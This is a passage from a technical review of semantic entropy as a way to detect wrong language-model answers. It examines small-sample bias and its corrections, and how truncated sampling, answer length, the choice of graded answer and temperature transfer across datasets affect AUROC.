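If the estimate were 0.2 too low on every question, AUROC would not change, and a deployed system could compensate by lowering its cutoff by 0.2. The questions also keep their order if the shortfall grows with the true entropy, as long as it grows more slowly than the entropy.

The problem arises when two questions with similar entropies have different shortfalls. According to the approximate formula, this happens when they have different numbers of possible meanings. Multiple-choice questions with the same number of options come closest to avoiding it. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies semantic entropy to such questions by treating each answer letter as a meaning, and adds the Miller–Madow correction. If every question has four options and the correction uses four as the number of meanings, it adds the same $3/2n$ to every score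 and can't affect AUROC. If it instead uses the number of letters observed, it adds more to questions whose samples contain more distinct letters, and can change how the questions rank.

Free-form questions vary widely in how many meanings a model might produce, especially across domains. A cutoff chosen on questions with a few likely answers will therefore be too high for questions that also have many unlikely answers, even if the exact entropies are comparable, because the estimates for questions with many unlikely answers fall further below the exact values.

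### How large the error is in practice

McCabe and colleagues measured the error on real questions from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, BioASQ and POTATO, their own small set of questions with several acceptable answers. They used five instruction-following models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p or top-k restriction.

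Nobody knows the exact semantic entropy of a real question, so the study used an estimate from 100 samples, calculated with the model's own probabilities, as the reference value. It measured the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates against this reference for the ordinary discrete score and two corrected versions. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the five models.

| Dataset | Discrete | Chao–Shen correction | Hybrid correction |
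|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The discrete score was much less accurate on biomedical questions. For the Gemma 3 model, its mean squared error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 1.79 on BioASQ. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.3 and 1.3, on a score that can't exceed 2.30 with ten samples. So ten samples can be adequate for a model on one dataset and far too few on another, even at the same temperature.

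The number of acceptable answers doesn't explain the differences between questions very well. For POTATO, McCabe and colleagues also drew 100 answers per question from GPT-4o-mini and had a person group them by meaning. The number of meanings in the model's answers had little correlation with the number of correct meanings. For example, a model asked to name any continent might name the same one nearly every time, and ten samples would then be plenty.

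The reference value is also biased low, though by less than the estimates it is used to check. The paper justifies stopping at 100 samples by reporting that each further group of ten adds little information well before that point. But with a long tail, these small additions can continue for many more samples. For question B, going from 90 to 100 samples raises the average estimate by only 0.01, even though it is still 10% too low. The true errors on BioASQ may therefore be larger than reported.

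Grouping errors can have the opposite effect, because separating answers that mean the same thing raises the estimate. On POTATO questions where the person had put all of GPT-4o-mini's answers in one group, the grouping method used in the experiments separated 11% of the pairs. Such errors have more chances to create an extra group among 100 samples than among ten, so some of the apparent shortfall at ten samples could come from errors in the 100-sample reference. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that grouping errors could offset the downward bias, but kept the grouping method fixed and did not measure the combined effect.

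Using the model's own probabilities doesn't remove the underestimate either, because the rescaling in the 2024 version also gives zero probability to meanings that didn't appear in the samples. In the experiments, that version underestimated the entropy by about as much as the discrete version did.

### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a habitat from a limited number of sightings. They usually count the species seen exactly once, because if there are many, there are probably others that haven't been seen at all.

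Let $f_1$ be the number of meanings that occur once among $n$ answers. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to the observed meanings, is

$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Chao–Shen estimator uses this in two ways. It multiplies each observed share $\hat p_i$ by $\hat C$, to leave room for the unseen meanings, and divides each term by the probability that the meaning would turn up at all in $n$ samples:

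$$\hat H_{CS}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\,\log(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

The division gives more weight to rare meanings, so that the ones in the sample stand in for similar ones outside it.

For question B, the most likely pattern in ten samples is eight copies of the main answer and one each of two rare ones, which gives a discrete score of 0.64. Two meanings occur only once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8 and the corrected score is 1.00, close to the true 1.10. For question A, the most likely pattern is a 6–4 split, in which no meaning occurs only once. The correction barely changes A's score, from 0.673 to 0.675, so in this case it restores the right order, with B above A.

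The coverage correction isn't reliable, because it depends on which answers the sample contains. For a 9–1 split from B, it raises the score only from 0.33 to 0.53, which is still below A's. In 11% of ten-sample runs for B, all ten answers agree, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected score is still zero.

The hybrid correction that McCabe and colleagues propose also uses how similar the answers are to each other. It relies on a measure from Lin and colleagues, which treats the answers as points in a network and weights each link by the grouping model's estimate of how strongly the two answers entail each other. The measure can give a fractional count of meanings, so two nearly equivalent answers count as somewhere between one meaning and two.

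The hybrid count is the larger of this soft count and the Good–Turing count, which is the observed number of meanings divided by $\hat C$. If every answer has a different meaning, the Good–Turing count is undefined and the hybrid uses the soft count alone. Dividing the observed number of meanings by the hybrid count gives a new coverage, which replaces $\hat C$ in the Chao–Shen formula. The soft count can exceed one even when all the answers fall into a single group, so the hybrid score can be above zero when the ordinary score is zero.

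One step in this construction is questionable. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of possible meanings that appear in the sample, but the Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of those meanings, which is how *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) defines coverage. Ten samples from B typically contain 14% of its meanings but cover 82% of its probability, so the Good–Turing count is between three and four instead of 21. Such a count can still be a useful score, but it isn't a realistic estimate of how many meanings the model could produce.

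The hybrid correction nevertheless had the lowest error for all five models on all four datasets. It cut the error on BioASQ by more than half, though the remaining mean squared error of 0.69 to 0.83 is still large. It can also overestimate. In three POTATO cases, the Gemma 3 model almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare second answer appeared in the first ten samples, and the corrected score was about ten times the reference value. The version that uses the model's probabilities is less affected by such rare answers because it gives them little weight.

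*SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample estimator based on the missing probability. Other estimators are Bayesian and start from a prior over the possible distributions.

### Better estimates and better error detection

McCabe and colleagues then tested whether more accurate estimates detect wrong answers better. They computed AUROC for eleven methods across the five models and three datasets, with ten samples per question. To combine the results, they compared the methods in pairs and calculated each method's overall strength from its wins, as in a chess rating. They repeated the comparisons with simulated noise in the AUROC values to get a 95% interval for each method's rank.

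| Method | What it uses | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Soft count of meanings | Degrees of entailment | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | Pairwise entailment labels | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | Groups and degrees of entailment | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | Model probabilities, no grouping | 3–4 |
| Hybrid-corrected entropy | Groups and degrees of entailment | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy | Word overlap between answers | 6 |
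| Plain count of meanings | Groups | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing count | Groups | 7–11 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Groups | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen-corrected entropy | Groups | 7–11 |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | Groups and model probabilities | 7–11 |

Two of the estimated counts of meanings beat every version of semantic entropy, except perhaps the hybrid-corrected version, whose interval touches the hybrid count's. The paper concludes that counts alone can outperform entropy estimates. This is surprising because a count ignores how the probability is divided among meanings, so it would treat a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split as equally uncertain.

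But the plain count and the Good–Turing count ranked no better than ordinary semantic entropy. The two successful counts both use degrees of entailment, and every method that compares answers by degree or in pairs ranked above every method that uses only the groups. The more likely explanation is that sorting answers into groups loses useful information, as Pawar and colleagues found with handwritten cheques, and counting may have contributed little to the two counts' success.

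Reducing the bias doesn't seem to be the reason either. The Chao–Shen correction lowered the mean squared error for every model on every dataset, but its rank for error detection is indistinguishable from the uncorrected score's. The hybrid-corrected entropy, which uses the same formula but includes the degrees of entailment in its coverage estimate, did better. A more accurate estimate of semantic entropy therefore isn't necessarily better at finding wrong answers.

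Predictive entropy, which ignores meaning, ranked above semantic entropy in these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did better than an entropy without grouping by meaning. The ranks don't show how large the differences are, since a method that wins every comparison by 0.005 would still rank high. They also come from only ten samples, so they don't show whether ordinary semantic entropy would catch up with more samples.

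### The claim that ten samples are enough

Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. On CoQA, they found no significant gain past ten samples, using OPT models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. They also found that the advantage of semantic entropy over an entropy that ignores meaning grew with the number of samples on both CoQA and TriviaQA.

This fits with the large errors that McCabe and colleagues report, since AUROC can stop improving while the estimates are still too low. CoQA is also an easy case. Even when the model was wrong, its ten answers to a question had fewer than two meanings on average, so the estimates are probably only slightly too low for most questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about BioASQ, where ten-sample estimates are much further off.

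One reason to use fewer samples is that they require less computation. Doubling the number of samples doubles the text generation and can roughly quadruple the number of comparisons between answers, from 45 pairs for ten answers to 190 for twenty. In practice, the number of comparisons grows more slowly because each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing group.

The 2023 paper also describes its estimator as unbiased, which is wrong. The estimator averages the negative log-probabilities of the observed groups $C_1,\dots,C_k$:

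$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

The estimator averages over meanings and counts each one once, however often it occurs. It would be unbiased if it averaged over all the sampled answers instead, so that a meaning with seven answers counted seven times, and if the probabilities of the meanings were known exactly. Even with exact probabilities and a sample large enough to contain every meaning, the estimator gives 0.71 for question A, close to the true 0.67, but 4.40 for question B, four times the true 1.10. The estimate for B is too high because its twenty rare answers make up only 20% of the probability but get 95% of the weight in the average.

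In practice, the probabilities are inexact because Kuhn and colleagues add up only the wordings that the model produced. If a meaning has ten equally likely wordings and the sample contains three, its estimated probability is three tenths of the true value, which raises the score further. So the discrete score tends to be too low, while the 2023 estimator can be much too high, increasingly so as rare meanings turn up. The 2023 estimator's results on sample size may not carry over to the discrete version. McCabe and colleagues know of no unbiased estimator that allows for unseen meanings.

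### Coding problems need more samples

Programs are a harder case than short answers because a program can be wrong in many ways. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how the semantic entropy of generated programs depends on the number of samples. They used GPT-4o at temperature 1 to solve 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

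The average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then more slowly up to 50, the largest number tested. If these values use natural logarithms, the highest entropy any problem can have is 1.61 with five samples and 2.30 with ten. The average with 30 samples is well above the five-sample limit and close to the ten-sample limit. GPT-4o solves some of these problems fairly consistently, which keeps their entropy low, so others probably have entropies too high for ten samples to measure.

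*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a similar rise when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered exam questions with step-by-step reasoning. The estimated entropy kept increasing from 4 samples to 64. This measure counts different wordings as different answers, so it would rise with the number of samples even if the model's conclusions never varied. In the coding study, by contrast, a new group means that a program behaves differently on at least one test input.

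Dai and colleagues chose 30 samples because the growth slows down there. They wanted a stable distribution for choosing a program by vote, so they didn't report how well the entropy detected wrong programs at each number of samples. The curve shows that a score computed from ten samples would be, on average, far below its value at 30. It doesn't show whether the ranking of problems by score would also change, which depends on how much the increase varies between problems.

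## Truncated sampling, answer length and the answer that is graded

Two studies that use the same model, temperature and number of samples can still get different semantic entropies for the same question if they exclude unlikely tokens in different ways or ask for answers of different lengths. Even if the entropies match, the studies can report different AUROCs if they grade different answers for correctness.

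### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated in a few of them. Both methods set the probability of the discarded tokens to zero and rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to one.

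A low temperature makes rare answers rarer, but truncation makes them impossible, so they won't appear however many samples one draws. Take questions A (two answers, at 0.6 and 0.4) and B (one answer at 0.8 and twenty at 0.01) again, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. A keeps both its answers, because the first alone falls short of 0.9. B keeps its main answer and ten of the rare ones, which together reach exactly 0.9. After rescaling, the main answer has a probability of 0.889 and each surviving rare answer 0.0111, so B's entropy is

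$$-0.889\log 0.889-10\times 0.0111\log 0.0111\approx 0.60$$

Without truncation, B's entropy was 1.10. A's entropy is 0.67 with or without truncation, so truncation alone has reversed the order of the two questions. With truncation, the gap between them is larger when ten samples are used. The average discrete estimates for A and B were both 0.62 without truncation, but with top-p at 0.9 the estimate for B falls to 0.35.

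The effect depends on the temperature, which normally acts before the cut:

| Temperature | A, with or without top-p | B, no top-p | B, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 2.25 | 2.05 |

With top-p at 0.9, the temperature at which A and B swap order rises from about 0.86 to just above 1. At temperatures below about 0.84, B's main answer has a probability of more than 0.9, so top-p removes every other answer and the entropy is exactly zero. The same happens to any question with one-token answers whose leading answer reaches 0.9. For example, if a question has two such answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, ten samples all agree about 35% of the time without top-p and always agree with it. Truncation can therefore create more of the zero-entropy ties that limit AUROC.

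A top-k of 50 would not change A or B, since B has only 21 answers, but a top-k of 5 would cut B's entropy to 0.26. Like temperature, truncation applies before answers are grouped and does not depend on their meaning. In the earlier example, two meanings are equally likely, but one has a single wording and the other has ten. A top-k of 5 removes six of the ten wordings, which lowers the second meaning's probability from 0.5 to 0.29.

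A top-p of 0.9 can restrict sentences much more than one-word answers, because the cut applies at every token. It can remove up to a tenth of the probability at each token, so after ten tokens the remaining answers may represent as little as 35% of the original probability ($0.9^{10}$).

As with temperature, whether truncation improves error detection depends on whether the rare answers it removes come mostly from questions the model gets wrong. There seems to be no published experiment that varies only top-p or only top-k and measures the AUROC of semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues left both settings to future work and compared ordinary sampling only with beam search. Farquhar and colleagues remark that details of the sampling scheme matter little, but they give no figures in their article to support this. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of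 Text Generation with Large Language Models*, conclude that researchers still have a limited understanding of how sampling affects uncertainty estimates.

### Truncation by default

Researchers can truncate without meaning to. The *Transformers documentation* lists the default settings of a widely used library for running language models, maintained by the company Hugging Face. Temperature and top-p both default to 1, and a top-p of 1 removes nothing, but top-k defaults to 50. Kuhn and colleagues generated their answers with this library and don't mention setting top-k, so their "multinomial sampling" may have been restricted to the 50 most likely tokens at each step. This would matter most at high temperatures, where more of the probability lies outside the top 50.

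A and B would rank in opposite orders under the different defaults that Lin and colleagues used. With LLaMA 2's defaults (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), A has an entropy of 0.64 and B has an entropy of zero, while with the other models' defaults A has 0.67 and B has 1.10. In the main text, Lin and colleagues say only that every model ran on its default configuration, and they list the settings in an appendix.

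LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for comparing uncertainty measures, has a more extreme default. Its *lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters* module sets top-k to 1. This has no effect while sampling is off, which is also the default. But someone who turned sampling on and left top-k at 1 would get the same answer every time, at any temperature. The toolkit may use other values when it computes semantic entropy.

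### Answer length

Longer answers tend to form more groups, because two answers share a group only if each entails the other. A detail that appears in only one answer is enough to separate them, even if both are right.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question but may add any of three true details, each independently with a probability of one half. There are eight equally likely combinations, and if the grouping model puts each in its own group, the semantic entropy is $\log 8$, or 2.08. Ten samples would form about six groups on average. If the prompt asked for the answer alone, the entropy would be zero, even though the model's uncertainty about the answer would be the same.

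Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and got answers averaging 96 characters. Their method sometimes grouped answers that differed by an added detail, such as "industrial sector" and "heavy industrial sector", and sometimes separated them, such as a year and a full date. They also ran a version that asked for answers as short as possible. Short answers can hide uncertainty, so they aren't always better for detecting errors. If a model is uncertain about the day of an event but not the year, the uncertainty only shows when it gives the full date.

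*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. This doesn't prove that longer answers create more groups, since a difficult question could lead to both longer answers and more disagreement. Testing whether length is the cause would require asking the same questions with different length instructions and keeping everything else fixed.

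Newer models may also write longer answers. Over five question-answering datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer and Phi-3-mini 4.9, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. These answers are still short, but the trend matters for the discrete score, which gives the same value to every question whose ten answers all fall into different groups. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose semantic nearest neighbor entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of groups. On SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and its advantage was especially large for questions with many groups.

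A limit on the number of tokens also affects how answers are grouped. The LM-Polygraph default of 100 new tokens is plenty for a trivia answer but could cut off a step-by-step solution to a mathematical problem before it reaches the result. Semantic entropy would then be calculated from unfinished solutions. Too much text is also a problem. The OPT models that Kuhn and colleagues used could answer a question and then, imitating the prompt, add another question and answer. Kuhn and colleagues removed this extra text, which could otherwise have split the answers into different groups.

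Answer length also affects grading. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer right if it overlapped enough with the reference answer, and then tried requiring an exact match. On TriviaQA, where answers are very short, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 39.4% but AUROC stayed at 0.828. On CoQA, where some answers are longer, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 64.6% and AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675. Farquhar and colleagues found that word overlap failed for full sentences, so they used GPT-4 to compare meanings instead. Their short-phrase and sentence experiments therefore differ in grading method as well as answer length.

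### Which answer is marked right or wrong

The graded answer can be generated at a different temperature from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues use 0.1 for the graded answer and 1 for the samples. For question A, the answer with probability 0.6 would be graded 98% of the time at temperature 0.1, but 60% of the time at temperature 1. Herbold and Lemmerich argue that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model, which would mean that Farquhar and colleagues measure one model's uncertainty and grade another model's answer.

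The choice of graded answer can change which sampling temperature looks best. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions like A and 100 like B. The model's leading answer is right on every A question and on 90 of the B questions, and all its other answers are wrong. Using exact entropies, no truncation and the expected numbers of right and wrong answers, the AUROCs are:

| Graded answer | Samples at 0.5 | Samples at 1 |
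|---|---|---|
| The most likely answer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| A separate answer at temperature 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| One of the samples | 0.66 | 0.43 |

If the most likely answer is graded, the only errors are on ten B questions. A sampling temperature of 1 is then better because it gives B the higher entropy. If the graded answer comes from a separate draw at temperature 1, the model gets 40 A questions and 28 B questions wrong. A sampling temperature of 0.5 is then better because it gives A the higher entropy.

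When the graded answer is one of the samples, lowering the sampling temperature also changes which answers are wrong. At 0.5, about 31 A questions and 10 B questions have wrong answers. AUROC is 0.66 instead of 0.57, although the scores and the ranking of the questions are the same in both cases. Such an experiment can't show that a change in AUROC comes from better uncertainty scores unless it also reports the result with the graded answers held fixed. Lin and colleagues grade their samples, so this problem applies to their additional runs at a temperature of 0.5.

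Kuhn and colleagues generated the graded answer separately, using beam search with random sampling and five beams. They don't state its temperature. Their plots show accuracy falling as the temperature rises, which wouldn't happen if the graded answer were generated at a fixed temperature. Either the plots show the accuracy of the samples, or the temperature of the graded answer rose too. If it rose too, their best temperature of 0.5 partly reflects a change in which answers were wrong, and it might not be the best for someone who generates the graded answer at a fixed temperature of 0.1.

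Nguyen and colleagues found that a different temperature worked best for their own score. With ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the score's AUROC was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.79 at 1 and 0.72 at 2. Their model, dataset and score all differ from those of Kuhn and colleagues, so the disagreement can't be attributed to grading alone.

The choice of graded answer matters more on some datasets than on others. Lin and colleagues calculated how well an ideal score could reject wrong answers, measured by the average accuracy of the answers that remain. They did this for a score that gives every answer to a question the same value, as semantic entropy does, and for one that can rate each answer separately. The difference between the two results reflects how often the samples for one question include both right and wrong answers.

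| Model | TriviaQA, by question | TriviaQA, by answer | Natural Questions, by question | Natural Questions, by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 87.0 | 91.2 | 47.7 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 90.7 | 92.0 |

For all three models, the difference is larger on Natural Questions, where they are also less accurate. Marking a different sample would therefore change more grades there than on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 has even smaller differences at a temperature of 1 than LLaMA 2 has with its low default temperature and top-p restriction, so those settings may not explain LLaMA 2's small differences.

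### Models without a temperature control

Some commercial models don't let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, launched in 2024 with temperature and top-p both fixed at 1. Someone computing semantic entropy for such a model can still choose the number of samples, the prompt and the length limit, but can't apply a temperature tuned on another model.

A fixed temperature also rules out generating a separate answer at 0.1 for grading. One substitute is to grade the most common meaning among the samples, but this doesn't always select the more likely answer. For question A, with ten samples at temperature 1 and ties broken at random, it would do so only about 73% of the time. An AUROC obtained this way isn't directly comparable with one from a protocol that grades a low-temperature answer.

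## How well a temperature carries over to a new kind of question

Someone who tunes the sampling temperature on trivia questions and then applies it to biomedical ones may get a lower AUROC than they would by tuning on the biomedical questions directly. The difference is the transfer loss. If $T_i^*$ is the temperature with the highest AUROC on dataset $i$, using it on dataset $j$ costs

$$L_{i\to j}=\mathrm{AUROC}_j(T_j^*)-\mathrm{AUROC}_j(T_i^*)$$

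The loss is zero if both datasets have the same best temperature, or if their best temperatures give the same AUROC on dataset $j$. $T_j^*$ is called the oracle temperature for dataset $j$ because finding it requires graded answers to the same questions it will be used on.

### An experiment with four models and four datasets

Cecere and colleagues measured losses of this kind with Falcon-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Falcon-40B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions for general knowledge, SVAMP for arithmetic and BioASQ for biomedicine. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset except SVAMP, which has fewer, so they used all of its questions.

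Five sentence-length answers were sampled for each question at temperatures between 0.1 and 1. One language model grouped these answers by meaning, and another graded a separate answer. The graded answer was always generated at a temperature of 0.1, so any change in AUROC comes only from a change in the uncertainty scores.

No single temperature was best for every model and dataset. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP. With Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 1.0, the highest temperature tested, so a higher one might have done better.

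Falcon-40B is the only one of the four models without instruction training. Its lower best temperature on TriviaQA fits the earlier suggestion that instruction-trained models need a higher temperature because their answers vary less to begin with. But the two Falcon models also differ in size, so comparing them can't confirm that suggestion.

### Four ways to choose the temperature

Cecere and colleagues compared four strategies:

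- The oracle temperature is the single temperature with the best result on the test questions.
- The best average temperature comes from other models and other datasets. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, they left out every result that involved either Falcon-40B or SVAMP, averaged the rest at each temperature, and took the temperature with the highest average.
- The random temperature is a single temperature picked blindly. They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results.
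- Monte Carlo Temperature, their own proposal, uses a different temperature for each of the five samples.

The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy under each strategy. Llama 3.1 is missing because the service used to run it didn't provide token probabilities.

| Model | Dataset | Oracle | Best average | Random | Mixed (Monte Carlo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.807 | 0.772 | 0.735 | 0.786 |
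| | Natural Questions | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| | SVAMP | 0.663 | 0.634 | 0.636 | 0.676 |
| | BioASQ | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.721 | 0.739 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.705 |
| | SVAMP | 0.813 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.762 |
| | BioASQ | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.690 |
| Falcon-40B | TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.809 |
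| | Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.721 |
| | SVAMP | 0.768 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.781 |
| | BioASQ | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.727 |

The temperature that works best on average sometimes matches the oracle, as it does for Falcon-7B-Instruct on both BioASQ and Natural Questions. The worst case is Falcon-40B on SVAMP, where AUROC falls from 0.768 to 0.654. Since 0.5 is chance, the score loses more than 40% of its advantage over guessing.

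Across all the uncertainty measures in the study, the average loss relative to the oracle was 5.34% for the best average temperature, 5.85% for a random one and 3.77% for mixed temperatures. Tuning on other models and datasets was therefore hardly better than picking a temperature at random. Tuning helped somewhat more for semantic entropy alone, where the losses were 5.15%, 6.80% and 3.02% respectively.

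The overall averages include P(True), a measure in which the model evaluates whether its own answer is correct. P(True) had large losses under every strategy, and with Falcon-7B-Instruct on SVAMP it did worse than chance even at the oracle temperature. Mixed temperatures didn't help, since its average loss was 9.2% with them and 8.6% with the best average temperature.

On three of the four datasets, a randomly chosen temperature worked better for Falcon-40B than the temperature that did best on average. The reason probably has more to do with the model than with the questions. The two other models used to choose its semantic entropy setting were both trained to follow instructions. If they did best at temperatures near 1, as Falcon-7B-Instruct did on TriviaQA, averaging would have led to a temperature far above the 0.3 that worked well for Falcon-40B on SVAMP.

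Llama 3.1, the newest of the four models, lost little at the temperature that was best on average. With discrete semantic entropy, it lost nothing on SVAMP, 0.4% on Natural Questions, 1.3% on TriviaQA and 4.1% on BioASQ.

### How mixed temperatures work

Monte Carlo Temperature varies the temperature across samples to avoid relying on a single value that may be badly wrong. In this experiment, it drew five temperatures without replacement from a list of five: 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. Every question therefore got one sample at each temperature, and only the order was random.

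Mixing temperatures still lowers the score more for some kinds of question than for others. Suppose question A has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and question B has one answer with probability 0.8 and twenty with probability 0.01 each. Five samples at temperature 1 give an average discrete score of 0.56 for A and 0.47 for B. Five samples at the mixed temperatures give 0.47 for A and 0.14 for B. A fixed temperature of 0.75 would give the same average score for B.

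Samples at low temperatures almost always give the leading answer. All five samples for B agree 74% of the time with mixed temperatures, compared with 33% at temperature 1. Mixing could therefore increase the number of zero-entropy ties in a dataset. The range of temperatures also still has to be chosen, and a range of 0.5 to 1.5 would give different scores.

Mixing seems to prevent the worst failures. Its largest loss for semantic entropy was 8.5%, compared with 14.8% for the best average temperature. But it had the higher AUROC in only seven of the twelve cases, and across all the measures it did better 63% of the time.

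### How much of the drop comes from the temperature

At its best temperature on TriviaQA, Falcon-40B has an AUROC of 0.845. On SVAMP with the best average temperature, it has 0.654. The gap of 0.191 has two parts:

$$0.845-0.654=(0.768-0.654)+(0.845-0.768)=0.114+0.077$$

The 0.114 is transfer loss, which using the best temperature for SVAMP would recover. The other 0.077 would remain. The table separates these two parts for all three models.

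| Model | New dataset | Gap from TriviaQA | Transfer loss | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |
| | SVAMP | 0.173 | 0.028 | 0.145 |
| | BioASQ | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| | SVAMP | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| | BioASQ | 0.122 | 0.026 | 0.096 |
| Falcon-40B | Natural Questions | 0.135 | 0.026 | 0.109 |
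| | SVAMP | 0.191 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| | BioASQ | 0.163 | 0.060 | 0.103 |

The average gap is 0.117, of which 0.035 is transfer loss, so about 70% of the gap would remain even with the best single temperature for each dataset. Temperature accounts for most of the gap in only two cases, both on SVAMP. With Mistral, semantic entropy detects errors on arithmetic questions nearly as well as on trivia when the temperature is chosen to suit arithmetic.

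The gap is measured from a TriviaQA result that already benefited from tuning. With the temperature that is best on average used for both datasets, Falcon-40B's AUROC falls from 0.810 on TriviaQA to 0.654 on the other dataset, a gap of 0.156. About half of this gap comes from the temperature, because TriviaQA also has a transfer loss of 0.035.

TriviaQA had the second-highest average transfer loss, at 0.053, after SVAMP at 0.067. The loss was 0.029 for BioASQ and 0.011 for Natural Questions. A temperature can therefore carry over badly to ordinary trivia and fairly well to biomedical questions, even though McCabe and colleagues found that small samples give much less accurate entropy estimates on BioASQ.

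These are not quite the losses in the formula at the start of the section, because Cecere and colleagues did not tune the temperature on TriviaQA alone and then apply it elsewhere. The best average temperature comes from several datasets, which could make it more robust than one tuned only on trivia, but also from different models, which could make it worse. People who use the score in a new domain often keep the same model and change only the questions, so their loss could be larger or smaller than the ones in the table.

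### Why difficulty complicates the comparison

Falcon-40B's remaining 0.077 drop on arithmetic may not be due to the subject alone, because the datasets also differ in difficulty, answer format and how reliably a model can grade the answers. Even with the subject and temperature held fixed, a different mix of easy and hard questions can change AUROC a great deal.

Suppose a score separates easy questions from hard ones and does nothing else. The model answers 90% of the easy questions correctly and 30% of the hard ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, 87.5% of the wrong answers come from hard questions and 75% of the right answers come from easy ones. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is

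$$0.875\times0.75+\tfrac12(0.875\times0.25+0.125\times0.75)\approx0.81$$

In a dataset with only the hard questions, every question has the same score and AUROC is 0.5. Someone comparing the two datasets might conclude that the score had failed to carry over to a new domain, when only the range of difficulty changed.

Difficulty can also affect the transfer loss. Falcon-40B might do best at a low temperature on SVAMP because the questions are arithmetic, or because its mistakes there are mostly between two close answers. Hard trivia questions with the same pattern of mistakes might also favour a temperature of 0.3. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could match questions from the two datasets by how often the model answers them correctly, then vary the temperature within the matched sets.

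The size of the loss also depends on the metric. Lin and colleagues used the average accuracy of the answers left after rejection. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, using the best average temperature lowers this accuracy from 0.705 to 0.649, a loss of 8%, compared with 15% in AUROC. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the loss is 1% in accuracy and 11% in AUROC.

A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the share of answers flagged as uncertain that are wrong, averaged over cutoffs. By this metric, Mistral's loss on TriviaQA is 30%. The selected temperature may differ between metrics, so these percentages may come from different samples. Still, for someone who only wants to reject the least reliable answers, a poor temperature may do more or less harm than the AUROC indicates.

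### How precise the AUROC values are

An AUROC from 1,000 questions would change somewhat with a different 1,000 questions. For $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers and an AUROC of $A$, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w n_r}$$

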